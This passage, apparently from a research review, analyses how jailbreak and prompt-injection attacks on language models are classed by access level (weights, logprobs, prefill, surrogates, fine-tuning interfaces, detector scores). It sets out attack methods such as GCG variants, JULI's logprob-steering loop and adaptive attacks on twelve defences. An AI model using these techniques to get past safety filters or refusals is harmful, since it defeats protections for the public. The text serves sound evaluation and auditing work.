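A real test runs a particular attack $a$, which may be far from the best one:

$$r_a \geq r^*(C')$$

These two statements don't relate $r_a$ to $r^*(C)$. A defence might hold on 60% of requests against GCG but only 20% against a skilled person typing into a chat window. A white-box attacker could then do better than GCG by copying that person's method, but a tester who ran only GCG would not know that.

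The argument assumes equal budgets as well as access to any safety filter. A text-only attacker runs the model on the provider's computers, while someone who has downloaded a very large model may not be able to afford as many runs.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box result as an upper limit on a defence's true robustness, since the attack may have missed some weaknesses. It also calls the result a conservative estimate of robustness against attackers with less access, because they "should not be stronger". This is true of the best white-box attacker, but a particular white-box attack can be weaker than one that needs less access. *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve defences it tested, calls current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommends searching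 in text instead.

Chen and colleagues' own experiments show how easily a white-box test can go wrong. They built a stronger version of GCG and tested it on Llama 3 8B behind a filter that rejects unnatural text. They changed one part of the attack at a time, running each version three times on the same 50 requests. The first five rows of the table cover attacks of up to 100 steps.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate | Range over three runs |
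|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 88.0% | 86–90% |
| Search ignores the filter | 8.0% | 0–22% |
| Search and final test split the text differently | 9.3% | 4–16% |
| Gradient chooses the candidates | 42.7% | 4–82% |
| Every request starts from the same suffix | 36.0% | 30–46% |
| Standard version, up to 500 steps | 99.3% | 98–100% |

A tester who forgot to include the filter in the search would have concluded that the defence stopped 92% of attacks. The splitting error is less obvious. The search edits a list of tokens, but the finished prompt is sent as text, which the software may split into different tokens, and an extra space can stop a suffix from working.

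Adding gradients gave the attack more information but roughly halved its success rate. The size of the drop is uncertain, since the three runs ranged from 4% to 82%. Each search also started from the suffix found for the previous request, so one bad result could have affected many later ones.

The stronger attack left most of the fixed defences with almost no robustness, but defences that make random changes to the prompt still appeared to hold on 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues think much of this robustness is illusory, because randomness makes it hard to measure which of the search's changes helped. They reason that 20 extra tokens are enough to make a detector classify a harmful request as safe, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. The model's reply would then be harmless, so the example shows that the detector's verdict is easy to change, but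 not that the whole system is easy to misuse.

Chen and colleagues counted a defence as successful only if the reply contained a recognisable refusal. Earlier comparisons of judges found that this method counts many useless replies as successful attacks, so "0% robustness" may exaggerate how much help an attacker would get.

If a detector averages its decisions over many randomly altered copies of a prompt, a defender can prove that changing a few tokens won't reverse the result. The proof covers every attacker, including one with the weights, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. For a GPT-4o detector on AdvBench requests, Chen and colleagues could guarantee the result against an average of 2.02 token changes anywhere in the prompt. For a Llama 3 8B detector, with changes restricted to a suffix, the average was 6.41. Real attacks often change 20 or more tokens, so most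 of the range between the proven limits and known attacks remains unexplored.

### Training interfaces

Customers can fine-tune some hosted models on their own data without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues mention OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5 as an early example.

A fine-tuning service doesn't fit the usual categories. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) class fine-tuning attacks as white-box and write that they require access to the parameters. Charnock and colleagues class training on custom data as grey-box access and reserve white-box access for users who can also choose the loss function. A capability profile should list the permission to train and any information the provider returns about the training.

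Training can weaken a model's safeguards more permanently than a prompt can, because a jailbreak has to succeed with each new request, whereas a retrained model may comply with harmful requests that don't use one. Wu and colleagues summarise several studies in which a small number of harmful or carefully selected examples substantially weakened safety training. The change affects only the customer's version, so it doesn't show that the public model has become easier to attack. Providers can screen the uploaded data, test the new version before releasing it to the customer, and keep a separate safety filter in place.

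The interface may also reveal information about the original model. Training software commonly reports a loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to the replies in the training data. For a single example, this is the same kind of score that GCG minimises. A provider that returns no logprobs could therefore still reveal similar information through its training service. Pandya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Labunets and others that investigated using this route for prompt-injection attacks on proprietary models.

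An attacker can learn much more from the loss on each example than from an average over thousands, and less from a rounded value than from an exact one. Withholding the loss would hinder honest customers too, because they use it to check whether training is going well. A provider could instead report only averages over large batches, which would still let customers see whether the loss was falling.

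### Access for auditors

A company can keep its weights private and still give outside auditors more access than its customers have, and Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should. The external audits known at the time had relied mainly on queries. Auditors can find failures with a limited number of queries, but they can't rule out failures they didn't find. Auditors who see only the final reply also can't test a filter separately from the model. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

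Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its replies to users who describe themselves as liberal or conservative. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier on them to detect which description the user gave. If no classifier can detect this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar replies, but like a failed attack it is inconclusive, because a better classifier might have succeeded.

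"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues for white-box access partly on the grounds that white-box attacks are stronger. Much of its evidence for this comes from image models, and it acknowledges that some black-box methods were competitive on language models. Later results on GCG, a gradient-based attack, make this argument less persuasive. The paper's other reasons don't depend on gradients. Retraining can reveal abilities that a model normally refuses to show, and an auditor who can inspect each component can tell which one failed. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

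*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with the view that black-box access alone is not enough. Behavioural evidence is also easier to judge than evidence from a model's internals, because anyone can recognise a harmful reply, but it takes an expert to explain what a pattern in the activations means.

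Several later proposals divide auditor access into levels. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses four, including Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on the model but not copy its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and lists outside-the-box access separately. In January 2026 it described all access beyond black-box as "currently highly limited". Charnock and colleagues suggest matching their three levels to the release. Query access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities, or a decision that depends on the audit, could justify white-box access.

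Companies have good reasons to be cautious about granting white-box access. Outsiders could leak trade secrets, or use a version of the model without safeguards for their own purposes. Auditors who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Even partial access can reveal more than a company intends, as when researchers recovered the widths of OpenAI models from logprobs.

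Casper and colleagues reply that these risks are manageable. Auditors could work through a restricted interface, or develop their tests on a mock model and submit them for the company to run on the real one. For full access, they could work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts could require confidentiality and prohibit conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies already accept a similar risk from employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

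These measures protect the weights better than they protect the findings. An auditor can't memorize a large model's weights but could memorize a short jailbreak that works on many requests. Casper and colleagues also warn that some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the withheld weights, while sharing a small part of the weights might be harmless. Secure access also takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that some privacy tools still require every party to be online at once.

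Limiting auditors to the access a real attacker would have, as some companies may want, would be a fair test of one attack but a poor way to find out what a large public might eventually discover. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply once in a million requests. An auditor would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas a service that received ten million similar requests would produce it about ten times on average. With logprobs and prefill, the auditor could calculate the probability of a known reply directly.

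Auditors also have less time than attackers. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's Code of Practice, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Extra access can partly make up for the lack of time. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly recommends telling human testers how a defence works, even though real attackers might have to discover it themselves.

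An audit should report both the auditor's access and the assumed attacker's access, because the two serve different purposes. If an auditor retrains a model and finds that it can give dangerous advice, the result shows that the public depends on the model's refusals and the surrounding filters for protection, but not that a chat user could get past them. The auditor can then test those protections on the deployed service, using only a customer's permissions.

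## How white-box and score-based attacks come to be called black-box

Researchers disagree on what to call an attack that reads a model's output scores. In their 2025 survey of GPT and DeepSeek models, Wu and colleagues classify such attacks as white-box, because reading the model's probabilities assumes "partial internal access". Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, call them grey-box. *The Attacker Moves Second* has a setting named "Blackbox (with logits)", in which the attacker sees a score for every possible token. Mia and colleagues (September 2026) exclude logits from black-box access and list them with parameters and gradients as white-box information.

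One attack can therefore have several labels. Park and colleagues call the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues grey-box because it reads logprobs, while *TASO* calls it black-box because it uses no gradients. It would probably be white-box under Mia and colleagues' definition, although they mention logits, not logprobs.

Even GCG, the standard example of a white-box attack, needs gradients only to shortlist candidate suffixes. The version that Pandya and colleagues ran with random swaps could therefore work from scores alone, and its label depends on whose definitions a reader adopts.

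### Different definitions and wrong labels

Under the matching rule, a label is wrong if the attack needs access that the paper's own threat model doesn't grant. None of these researchers made a mistake simply by defining black-box access differently. A paper that defines it to include logprobs can use them without mislabeling its attack, though the label may still mislead a reader who, like Luo and Han, takes "black-box" to mean text only.

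AutoDAN shows why the test needs care. Park et al. and Mia et al. call it white-box, but *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) includes it in a comparison of black-box attacks. AutoDAN is a genetic search: it starts with hand-written jailbreak prompts, combines and alters them, and keeps the ones that score best. It needs a score for each prompt but no gradient, and the score could come from the weights, from logprobs, or from a second model that reads the replies. He et al. ran AutoDAN on GPT-4o, among other models, and it succeeded on 29.5% of requests within 100 calls. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, so this version must have worked without them. Each label may be correct for a different version of the attack.

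Wu and colleagues describe AutoDAN as a gradient-based method that optimises a suffix one token at a time. This doesn't resemble the genetic search, so they probably mean another attack with the same name.

### Transfer attacks

A gradient attack most often gets labeled black-box because its author describes only the final step. As Suya and colleagues point out, a transfer attack begins with white-box access to a local surrogate. If a paper leaves out that step, the attack seems to need only a text box.

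This usage dates back to at least 2016, when *Transferability in Machine Learning* used "black-box attacks" for attacks built on a surrogate model. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, calls transfer the basis of a major class of black-box attacks. The overview also distinguishes between two ways of training the surrogate. An attacker who trains it on their own data has to rely partly on luck for the attack to transfer. One who trains it to mimic the target can improve the odds with more effort, but has to query the target, so a limit on queries would hinder only this second attacker.

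There are good reasons to call a transfer attack black-box. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, defines a "transfer-based black-box" attacker as one with full access to one or more surrogates, no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and no queries to the target while building the attack. On this view, access is a relation between an attacker and one particular model. When the attacker uses the prompt or picture, the target receives an ordinary input and returns an ordinary output. Calling the attack "white-box" could also mislead a provider into thinking that keeping its own weights private would stop it.

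That defence is convincing for a paper that names the surrogate and explains how the attack used it. The label "black-box" alone, as in a table that puts both kinds of attack in one column, leaves out what each attack requires. In both PAIR and a transferred GCG attack, the attacker sends text to the target and reads text back, but PAIR needs a capable attacker model and perhaps twenty queries, while the GCG attack needs the weights of a similar model and perhaps one query. The surrogate's similarity to the target also matters a great deal, as *One Leak Away* found for attackers who knew the target's base model.

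The defence also does not cover cases where the surrogate and the target are the same model. If a researcher optimises a suffix using the weights of Llama 3 and then tests it by sending text to Llama 3, the final step looks the same as in a transfer attack. But no transfer has taken place, and building the attack required white-box access to the target.

Some attacks use a surrogate and the target together. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes an attack on image classifiers that takes most of its search directions from a surrogate's gradients and tries them on the target. GCQ, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, uses a surrogate to choose which prompts to send to the target. These attacks need the surrogate's weights and the target's scores, so a single label can't describe the attacker's access.

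### Permissions that drop out of the description

Other extra permissions are easier to miss, because researchers may not think of them as permissions at all.

Logprobs are the most common example, and *TASO* is a useful case because it states its threat model clearly. Its attack alternates between two searches. The first tunes a suffix to make the reply begin with a compliant word. The second gives failed replies to an attacker model, which identifies what went wrong and adds an instruction to the prompt to prevent it. On proprietary models, the first search is the random search described above, so it needs a logprob at every step. *TASO* defines black-box access as querying a model through an interface that returns logprobs for the most likely tokens, so the label is correct by the paper's own definition.

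The related-work section of *TASO* gives a looser reason for the same label: random search is black-box because it "does not rely on gradient information". By that standard, an attack that needed the logit of every token would also be black-box. A table that copied only the label would omit the attack's need for logprobs, which determines where the full attack can run. On a service that doesn't return logprobs, an attacker could still use the second search but would need another source of scores for the first.

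*An open-weight model can substitute for a hosted service that gives less access.* Researchers often run an open-weight model on their own computer and attack it as if it were a hosted product. The local copy gives them access that the product may not, and it has no filter unless they add one. The substitution is fair if the attack uses only the access that the real service would give. Tests on hosted models can also omit part of the product. Wu and colleagues note that the OpenAI interface they used applied no additional moderation, so their results are for the model's raw replies.

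System prompts can change a result just as much. Park and colleagues built attacks on seven open models in their default state, then sent the same finished prompts to the same models with a system prompt describing a personality trait. Without an attack, every harmful request failed under every system prompt. When an attack was used, the system prompt had large effects that were hard to predict. The random search's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while AutoDAN's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2% under the least favourable prompt. The prompt that added 56 percentage points to the random search on Llama 2 7B added only 4 to PAIR and none to AutoDAN. In another test, 15 role prompts of the kind shared online changed a 14% success rate by between −10 and +50 points.

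The default figure of 2% is surprising, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 50% for their template and random search on Llama 2 7B. The two set-ups evidently differed in other ways.

Park and colleagues treat the system prompt as part of the target that the attacker doesn't choose, so their access labels don't depend on it. A researcher who tries several system prompts and reports the one that works best has used write access that a chat user lacks. This can happen by accident, because anyone who runs a model locally has to supply a chat template and decide whether to keep the default system prompt.

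Attacks are often labelled black-box without counting the feedback they get from a filter or judge. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, gives its black-box attacker the "final system outcome", including the model's reply whenever the defence lets a request through. The attacker can't inspect the defence but may learn from a missing reply that it blocked the request, which is a weak form of classifier feedback. The paper states what the attacker sees, so its label isn't wrong, but a reader who saw only the label wouldn't know that the attacker gets this signal.

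Judges raise a similar problem. He and colleagues stop each attack at the first reply that their evaluation judge marks as a success. This is a sensible way to measure how many calls an attack needed, but a real attacker doesn't have the benchmark's judge. They would have to read the replies or run their own judge, and they would make more calls whenever that judge missed a success. The protocol counts calls to the target and to the attacker model separately, but doesn't count calls to the evaluation judge.

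Finally, a provider can withdraw a feature after a paper appears, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with features that GCQ and prefill attacks relied on. The label "black-box" may have described the interface accurately at the time, but later readers can't tell from it that the attack needs access the provider has since removed.

### JULI and the width of "black-box"

Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, give the clearest example of how much one label can cover. Their attack starts from the observation that a model trained to refuse still knows the answer. For several models, more than 85% of the tokens in harmful replies were among the model's five likeliest at that position. The attack therefore doesn't try to disguise the request. It reads the model's scores and picks different tokens:

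1. The attacker asks the target for the next token and reads the logprobs.
2. A small network called BiasNet, which the attacker has trained on 100 harmful questions and answers, calculates an adjustment for each token.
3. The attacker draws a token from the adjusted scores and adds it to the reply.
4. The attacker sends the request and the partial reply back to the target, and repeats.

BiasNet converts scores for a whole vocabulary into a much shorter list of numbers and back. With an open model, it does this using the weights of the target's last layer, and Wang and colleagues call this the white-box setting. Without those weights, it uses a random matrix that the attacker optimises to keep the tokens distinct. Wang and colleagues call this the black-box setting because the attacker doesn't know the weights. They define a separate "top-*k*" setting for interfaces that return only a few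 logprobs, where the attacker gives every missing token a low score. In the appendix, however, they label all the rows for attacks that don't use the weights "Black-Box", whatever the number of logprobs.

The table gives the results on Llama 3 8B for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how informative and usable the harmful content was. Two authors also rated 120 replies by hand, and GPT-4's scores agreed with their ratings better than the two standard measures did.

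| Setting | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| White-box | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| Black-box, about 128,000 logprobs | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Black-box, 50 logprobs | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Black-box, 10 logprobs | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Black-box, 5 logprobs | 2.21 | 1.67 |

Removing access to the weights lowered the AdvBench score by 0.39, and cutting the logprobs from the full vocabulary to five lowered it by another 0.84. On MaliciousInstruct, the two drops were 0.30 and 1.16. On both benchmarks, the scores differed more within the "black-box" rows than between white-box and black-box, the distinction the labels emphasise.

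The score with five logprobs is 28% lower on AdvBench and 41% lower on MaliciousInstruct than the score with all of them, though Wang and colleagues call the two "comparable" and the overall decrease "not significant". Chance plays some part, since restarting BiasNet's matrix from five random seeds gave AdvBench scores between 2.30 and 2.82. Variation of that size could explain why five logprobs did slightly better than ten, but it is probably too small to explain the gap between five and 128,000.

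Access mattered more against a defended model. On a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt harmful replies, the AdvBench score fell from 2.35 in the white-box setting to 0.75 with an API customer's permissions. Access also mattered for LINT, an older attack that resamples parts of a reply. Its score on the undefended model fell from 2.25 to 0.93 when Wang and colleagues limited it to the top five tokens instead of the original 500.

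The black-box label is correct by the paper's definition, because none of those rows uses the target's weights. The paper's claim about commercial services doesn't depend on the longer lists of logprobs, because its attack scored 3.19 on Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's interface, which returned five logprobs. The next best attack scored 1.38. Interfaces usually return at most 20 logprobs, according to the paper, so customers would rarely have the access described in the rows with 50 and 128,000. Those rows show how much each restriction weakens the attack, but they would be misleading in a list of attacks on commercial services.

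A clearer problem is that the paper omits one of the attack's access requirements. According to its conclusion, the attack needs "only access to the target LLM's top-5 token log probabilities". But the algorithm for hosted models also needs a text-completion call that makes the target continue a partial reply at every step. On a chat interface, that means prefill or something very close to it. The table of access requirements covers weights and logprobs for six attacks but has no row for this permission. The published algorithm couldn't run on a service that returned five logprobs but always started a new reply, even though that service would meet the stated requirement.

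The attacker also has to know how the target splits text into tokens, which Wang and colleagues say is often public. The number of queries could be a bigger obstacle. The attack uses one query per token, so collecting the logprobs for 100 training answers of 300 tokens each would take 30,000 queries.

### A survey that contradicts its own labels

Wu and colleagues' survey mislabels TAP in its results section, listing it with GCG as a gradient-based white-box attack. The survey's own taxonomy describes TAP as a black-box attack in which a language model writes prompts and an evaluator discards the weak ones, and nothing in the survey's description involves a gradient.

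Some of the figures seem to be wrong as well as the label. In the white-box results, TAP's success rates on the five DeepSeek models are 32.54%, 34.36%, 37.94%, 36.18% and 39.25%. The black-box results give the same five figures for GCG-T, the transfer version of GCG. Two unrelated attacks would almost never match to two decimal places on five models, so one column is probably a copy of the other or has the wrong heading. Wu and colleagues conclude from the TAP column that larger DeepSeek models are only modestly more vulnerable to TAP, but the figures behind that conclusion may belong to GCG-T.

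The survey's label for H-CoT is also doubtful. It classifies the attack as logit-based and white-box, but describes it as putting a model's own reasoning traces back into the prompt. An attacker could do that with visible reasoning and an ordinary user turn, and the description doesn't mention logits. Every prompt changes a model's hidden states, so the survey's statement that the attack works by "manipulating hidden state representations" doesn't show that the attacker needs white-box access.

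GCG-T, by contrast, is correctly listed among the black-box attacks. Wu and colleagues explain that the attacker optimises the suffix on several open models and needs no internal access to the target, as is usual for a transfer attack.

### Why the loose labels last

Score-based attacks are called black-box partly because the term came from work on image classifiers, where it already covered attackers who could read a score for every class. *The Attacker Moves Second* uses the term in almost the same way for language models, since its black-box attacker with logits sees scores "for all possible classes or tokens". This access exposes far more scores in a language model: Llama 3 computes about 128,000 for every token it generates, while a classifier for the standard ImageNet categories returns 1,000 for each picture.

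A black-box label also makes an attack sound more relevant. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) says white-box methods are often infeasible against proprietary models and calls black-box attacks "a more practical and realistic threat vector". Luo and Han give a more careful reason for studying text-only attacks: a technique that works with so little access will also work with more. Their argument doesn't extend to an attack that needs logprobs, even one labeled black-box. The label's appeal gives researchers a motive to prefer it, but isn't evidence that any of them chose it to exaggerate. Some give up that advantage, as Pandya and colleagues do by declaring a white-box attacker.

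Convenience explains more of the cases described here than the wish to seem realistic does. Wu and colleagues' overview labels each attack either black-box or white-box, so an attack that reads scores has to go under one or the other. Mia and colleagues' taxonomy has the same two branches, and it puts BEAST, a search that uses no gradients, in the white-box branch with GCG. The wish to seem realistic can't explain how Wu and colleagues label TAP and H-CoT, because their own descriptions make both attacks look easier to carry out than the labels do.

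## Comparing attacks and defences across access levels

An attack's success rate depends partly on the attacker, so two rates are directly comparable only if both attackers had the same access and budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger, or which system is safer, are based on unlike comparisons or poor measurements. Researchers attacking image classifiers faced this problem years before jailbreaks existed, and some later repeated old comparisons under more equal conditions.

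### Surrogates, scores and time in image attacks

Suya and colleagues sorted the 164 attacks in their survey, published between 2014 and 2023, by four features:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few classes, or a score for every class
- how much the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data
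- whether the attacker has enough of that data to train a useful model

The type of feedback matters only to attackers who can query, so these features form a grid of 24 cells, half of them empty. Nobody had published an attack suited to someone with plenty of data that only partly resembled the target's, although Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case. The partial-information attack that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2018 was the only one designed for a target that returns scores for the top few classes, as many commercial services do.

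Surrogate models complicate the grid because an attacker who downloads a model trained on data like the target's benefits from that data without having it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify these attacks by the surrogate's training data, even if the attacker has no data.

Their main criticism is that researchers often compare a new attack with an older one that has less access. For example, the ODS-RGF attack uses the gradients of surrogate models to choose which changes to try on the target. Its inventors compared it with the Square Attack, a random search that reads the target's scores but uses no surrogates. ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries, which made it look like the better method.

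Suya and colleagues then added surrogates to the Square Attack as well. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first uses the surrogates to build altered pictures and sends them to the target. It runs the ordinary Square Attack only on the pictures for which this fails.

| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
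| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With the same access, the older method needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did. Most pictures probably never reached the random search. If a successful transfer took one query and the remaining pictures were as hard as usual, an average of 117 queries would mean that about 95% transferred immediately. The reduction in queries therefore depends on surrogates that closely resemble the target. Suya and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks became much less effective when the training data differed.

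They also tested how much seeing the classifier's scores helps an attacker. They adapted the Square Attack to a classifier that returns only the top class and its score, and allowed the attack up to 100,000 queries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The adapted attack easily beat the 2018 partial-information attack, but lost to SignFlip, which sees only labels, at most of the query limits.

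An attacker who can read the top score could ignore it and run SignFlip, so the extra information can't have made the task harder. Researchers had not found a good way to use it. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that read every score almost always succeeded. An attacker with the top score should fall somewhere between the two, but there was too little research on that setting to say where. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing any new attack with older ones that need only part of the available information.

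A fair comparison also depends on how researchers measure effort. Transfer attacks on images adjust a picture step by step on a surrogate, and papers usually allow each attack the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues instead allowed each attack 30 minutes for every five pictures. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM given the same number of steps, but better given the same time, because its steps were almost twice as fast. It succeeded less than 20% of the time at the usual limit of 40 steps, and nearly 80% with more steps.

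Attacks that query the target showed a similar reversal. A label-only method based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, did best when queries were scarce. RayS, a simpler label-only search, did much better when the researchers counted computing time on the attacker's own machine. The Bayesian method would therefore suit an attacker who fears being banned for making too many queries, while RayS would suit one with a slow computer and no query limit.

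Some of the tests were so easy that they could not separate good attacks from bad ones. When any wrong label counted as success, the Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of pictures with its first query, which only adds random noise. The attack has received no feedback by then, so this part of its success rate does not depend on the level of access.

These results come from earlier work in computer vision. Suya and colleagues ran their transfer tests on only 100 images and acknowledge that there is little evidence that rankings from image classifiers hold in other fields. The mistakes in the comparisons, however, are not specific to images.

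### Matching queries to language models

He and colleagues made a similar correction for jailbreaks in August 2026. Their protocol, Fair ASR, gives every attack the same maximum number of target calls for each harmful request. A target call is any reply that the target generates separately, including refusals, blocked replies and replies the attack collects while warming up. They report the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 calls to show how quickly each attack makes progress.

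They tested 11 attacks, all of which they class as black-box. Three use fixed templates, one is Best-of-N (BoN), and seven use an attacker model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two GPT-OSS models and GPT-4o, and the requests came from two public sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The table shows the average success rates, in per cent, of five of the attacks on JailbreakBench across all five targets. ReNeLLM uses an attacker model to rewrite each request and embeds the result in a scenario. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied archive of prompts and reuses the strategies it has learned.

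| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| BoN | 9.2 | 27.2 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but the ranking of the other attacks changed with the budget. TAP was well ahead of BoN at five calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100. Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, PAIR was last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. A paper's choice of budget could therefore change whether TAP or BoN came out ahead, and whether PAIR narrowly beat BoN or finished far behind it.

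CodeAttack, a simple method that uses eight fixed templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests with at most eight calls, compared with 70.3% for TAP with up to 100 calls. That comparison leaves out the work of writing the templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Target calls are also only some of the model calls an attack makes. To break 60% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call but an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. Someone worried about detection would prefer ReNeLLM, while someone who pays for the attacker model might prefer PAIR. ReNeLLM's counts exclude calls to the separate classifier that checks whether a rewritten request is still harmful.

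The choice of attacker model affected the ranking too. He et al. normally used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. When they switched to Mistral 7B, Rainbow Teaming's average on JailbreakBench fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, and it dropped from third place to fifth. They also set every target's temperature to 0, which removes one of the two sources of variation that BoN normally relies on, so BoN's scores are probably lower than they could be.

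Small differences in the rankings mean little. BoN doesn't use an attacker model, so changing that model should not have affected its results. Yet its HarmBench average was 81.3% in one set of results and 78.4% in the other, and its result on the smaller GPT-OSS model fell from 92.0% to 85.5%. If these were separate runs, chance alone can move one model's result by several points. To calculate confidence intervals, He and colleagues resampled the requests, but they note that these intervals don't include the variation from running an attack again.

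Rankings on one group of targets may not hold on another. In a second test with a limit of 20 calls, TAP beat ReNeLLM by 50% to 31% on GPT-5 and by 43% to 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while ReNeLLM won on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 54% to 12%. This test also used a stricter judge. ReCode, a new attack, had the highest average. He and colleagues designed it after seeing which methods worked in the first test, so someone else needs to check that result.

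Fair ASR matches the number of calls but does not test different levels of access, so it doesn't show, for instance, how much an attack would gain from logprobs. The targets also did not all return the same information. The interface for Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 40.4% of ReCode's calls as filtered, which is a form of classifier feedback. ReCode chooses its rewrites at random and doesn't use this signal, but an adaptive attack could. The protocol covers only attacks that send a single message, and it does not account for the length or price of each call.

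### A common currency for white-box attacks

Counting target calls works poorly for attackers who have the weights. A standard GCG search scores 256,000 candidate suffixes, but scoring a suffix doesn't require the model to generate a reply. Under the Fair ASR definition, the whole search might count as one target call.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares attacks by computation instead. It adds up the arithmetic operations used to run the target, compute gradients, run an attacker model and judge replies. This puts white-box and black-box attacks on one scale, and it suits a developer who tests an open model and pays for all the computing. He et al. object that outsiders can't measure the computation behind a closed model, and that two attacks with equal computation can carry very different risks of detection.

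*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for these tests, records queries, elapsed time and computation separately, and splits each between searching for a prompt and sampling replies. It counts each run of the model as one query, so the GCG search above would count as more than 256,000 queries. Researchers who compare attacks at equal numbers of queries therefore need to use the same definition of a query.

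Two attacks can match on any of these measures and still require different access. A white-box attack can use the same amount of computation as a text-only attack, but it cannot run on a service that keeps its weights private.

### Twelve defences and the access used against them

*The Attacker Moves Second* comes closer to covering several levels of access. It defines a white-box attacker, one who sees a score for every possible token, and one who sees only the output. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested, although most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

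They chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defence. They don't label the attacks with one of the three settings, but their descriptions show what each one used. The table lists the automated attacks. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model improves by trial and error using a numerical score.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | What the attack used | Success rate |
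|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | GCG | Weights | 96% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | RL | Scores for a chosen reply | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | RL | Scores for a chosen reply | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | RL | Scores for a chosen reply | 100% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks inputs with a secret key | RL | Scores from the model and the detector | Over 80% |
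| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats trusted text | Search | Text and tool calls | 95% or more |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | Search | Text and tool calls | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detects malicious text | Search | Text, tool calls, and the detector's score and decision | 90–94% |
| PIGuard | Detects malicious text | Search | Text, tool calls, and the detector's score and decision | 71% |
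| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Search | Text, tool calls and knowledge of the defence | 95% |

The researchers warn that the figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", because they tested each defence on the benchmark its own paper had used. The Data Sentinel figure is also a different kind of measurement from the others, because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

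The attacks also differ in access, sometimes in ways the three settings don't capture. The attacks on the four detectors used a numerical score from the detector, which many real services would not return. The RL attack on Data Sentinel used a score based partly on how likely the detector was to repeat its secret key. Computing that score required the key, which the defence depends on keeping secret. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker model was given its design.

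People broke the defences with less access than the automated attacks had. More than 500 participants in a prize competition tried to make AI agents carry out planted instructions. They could watch an agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them which defences were in use. At least one participant succeeded in every challenge, including those with detectors. This is better evidence against the detectors than the automated results, because these attackers didn't need the detector's score.

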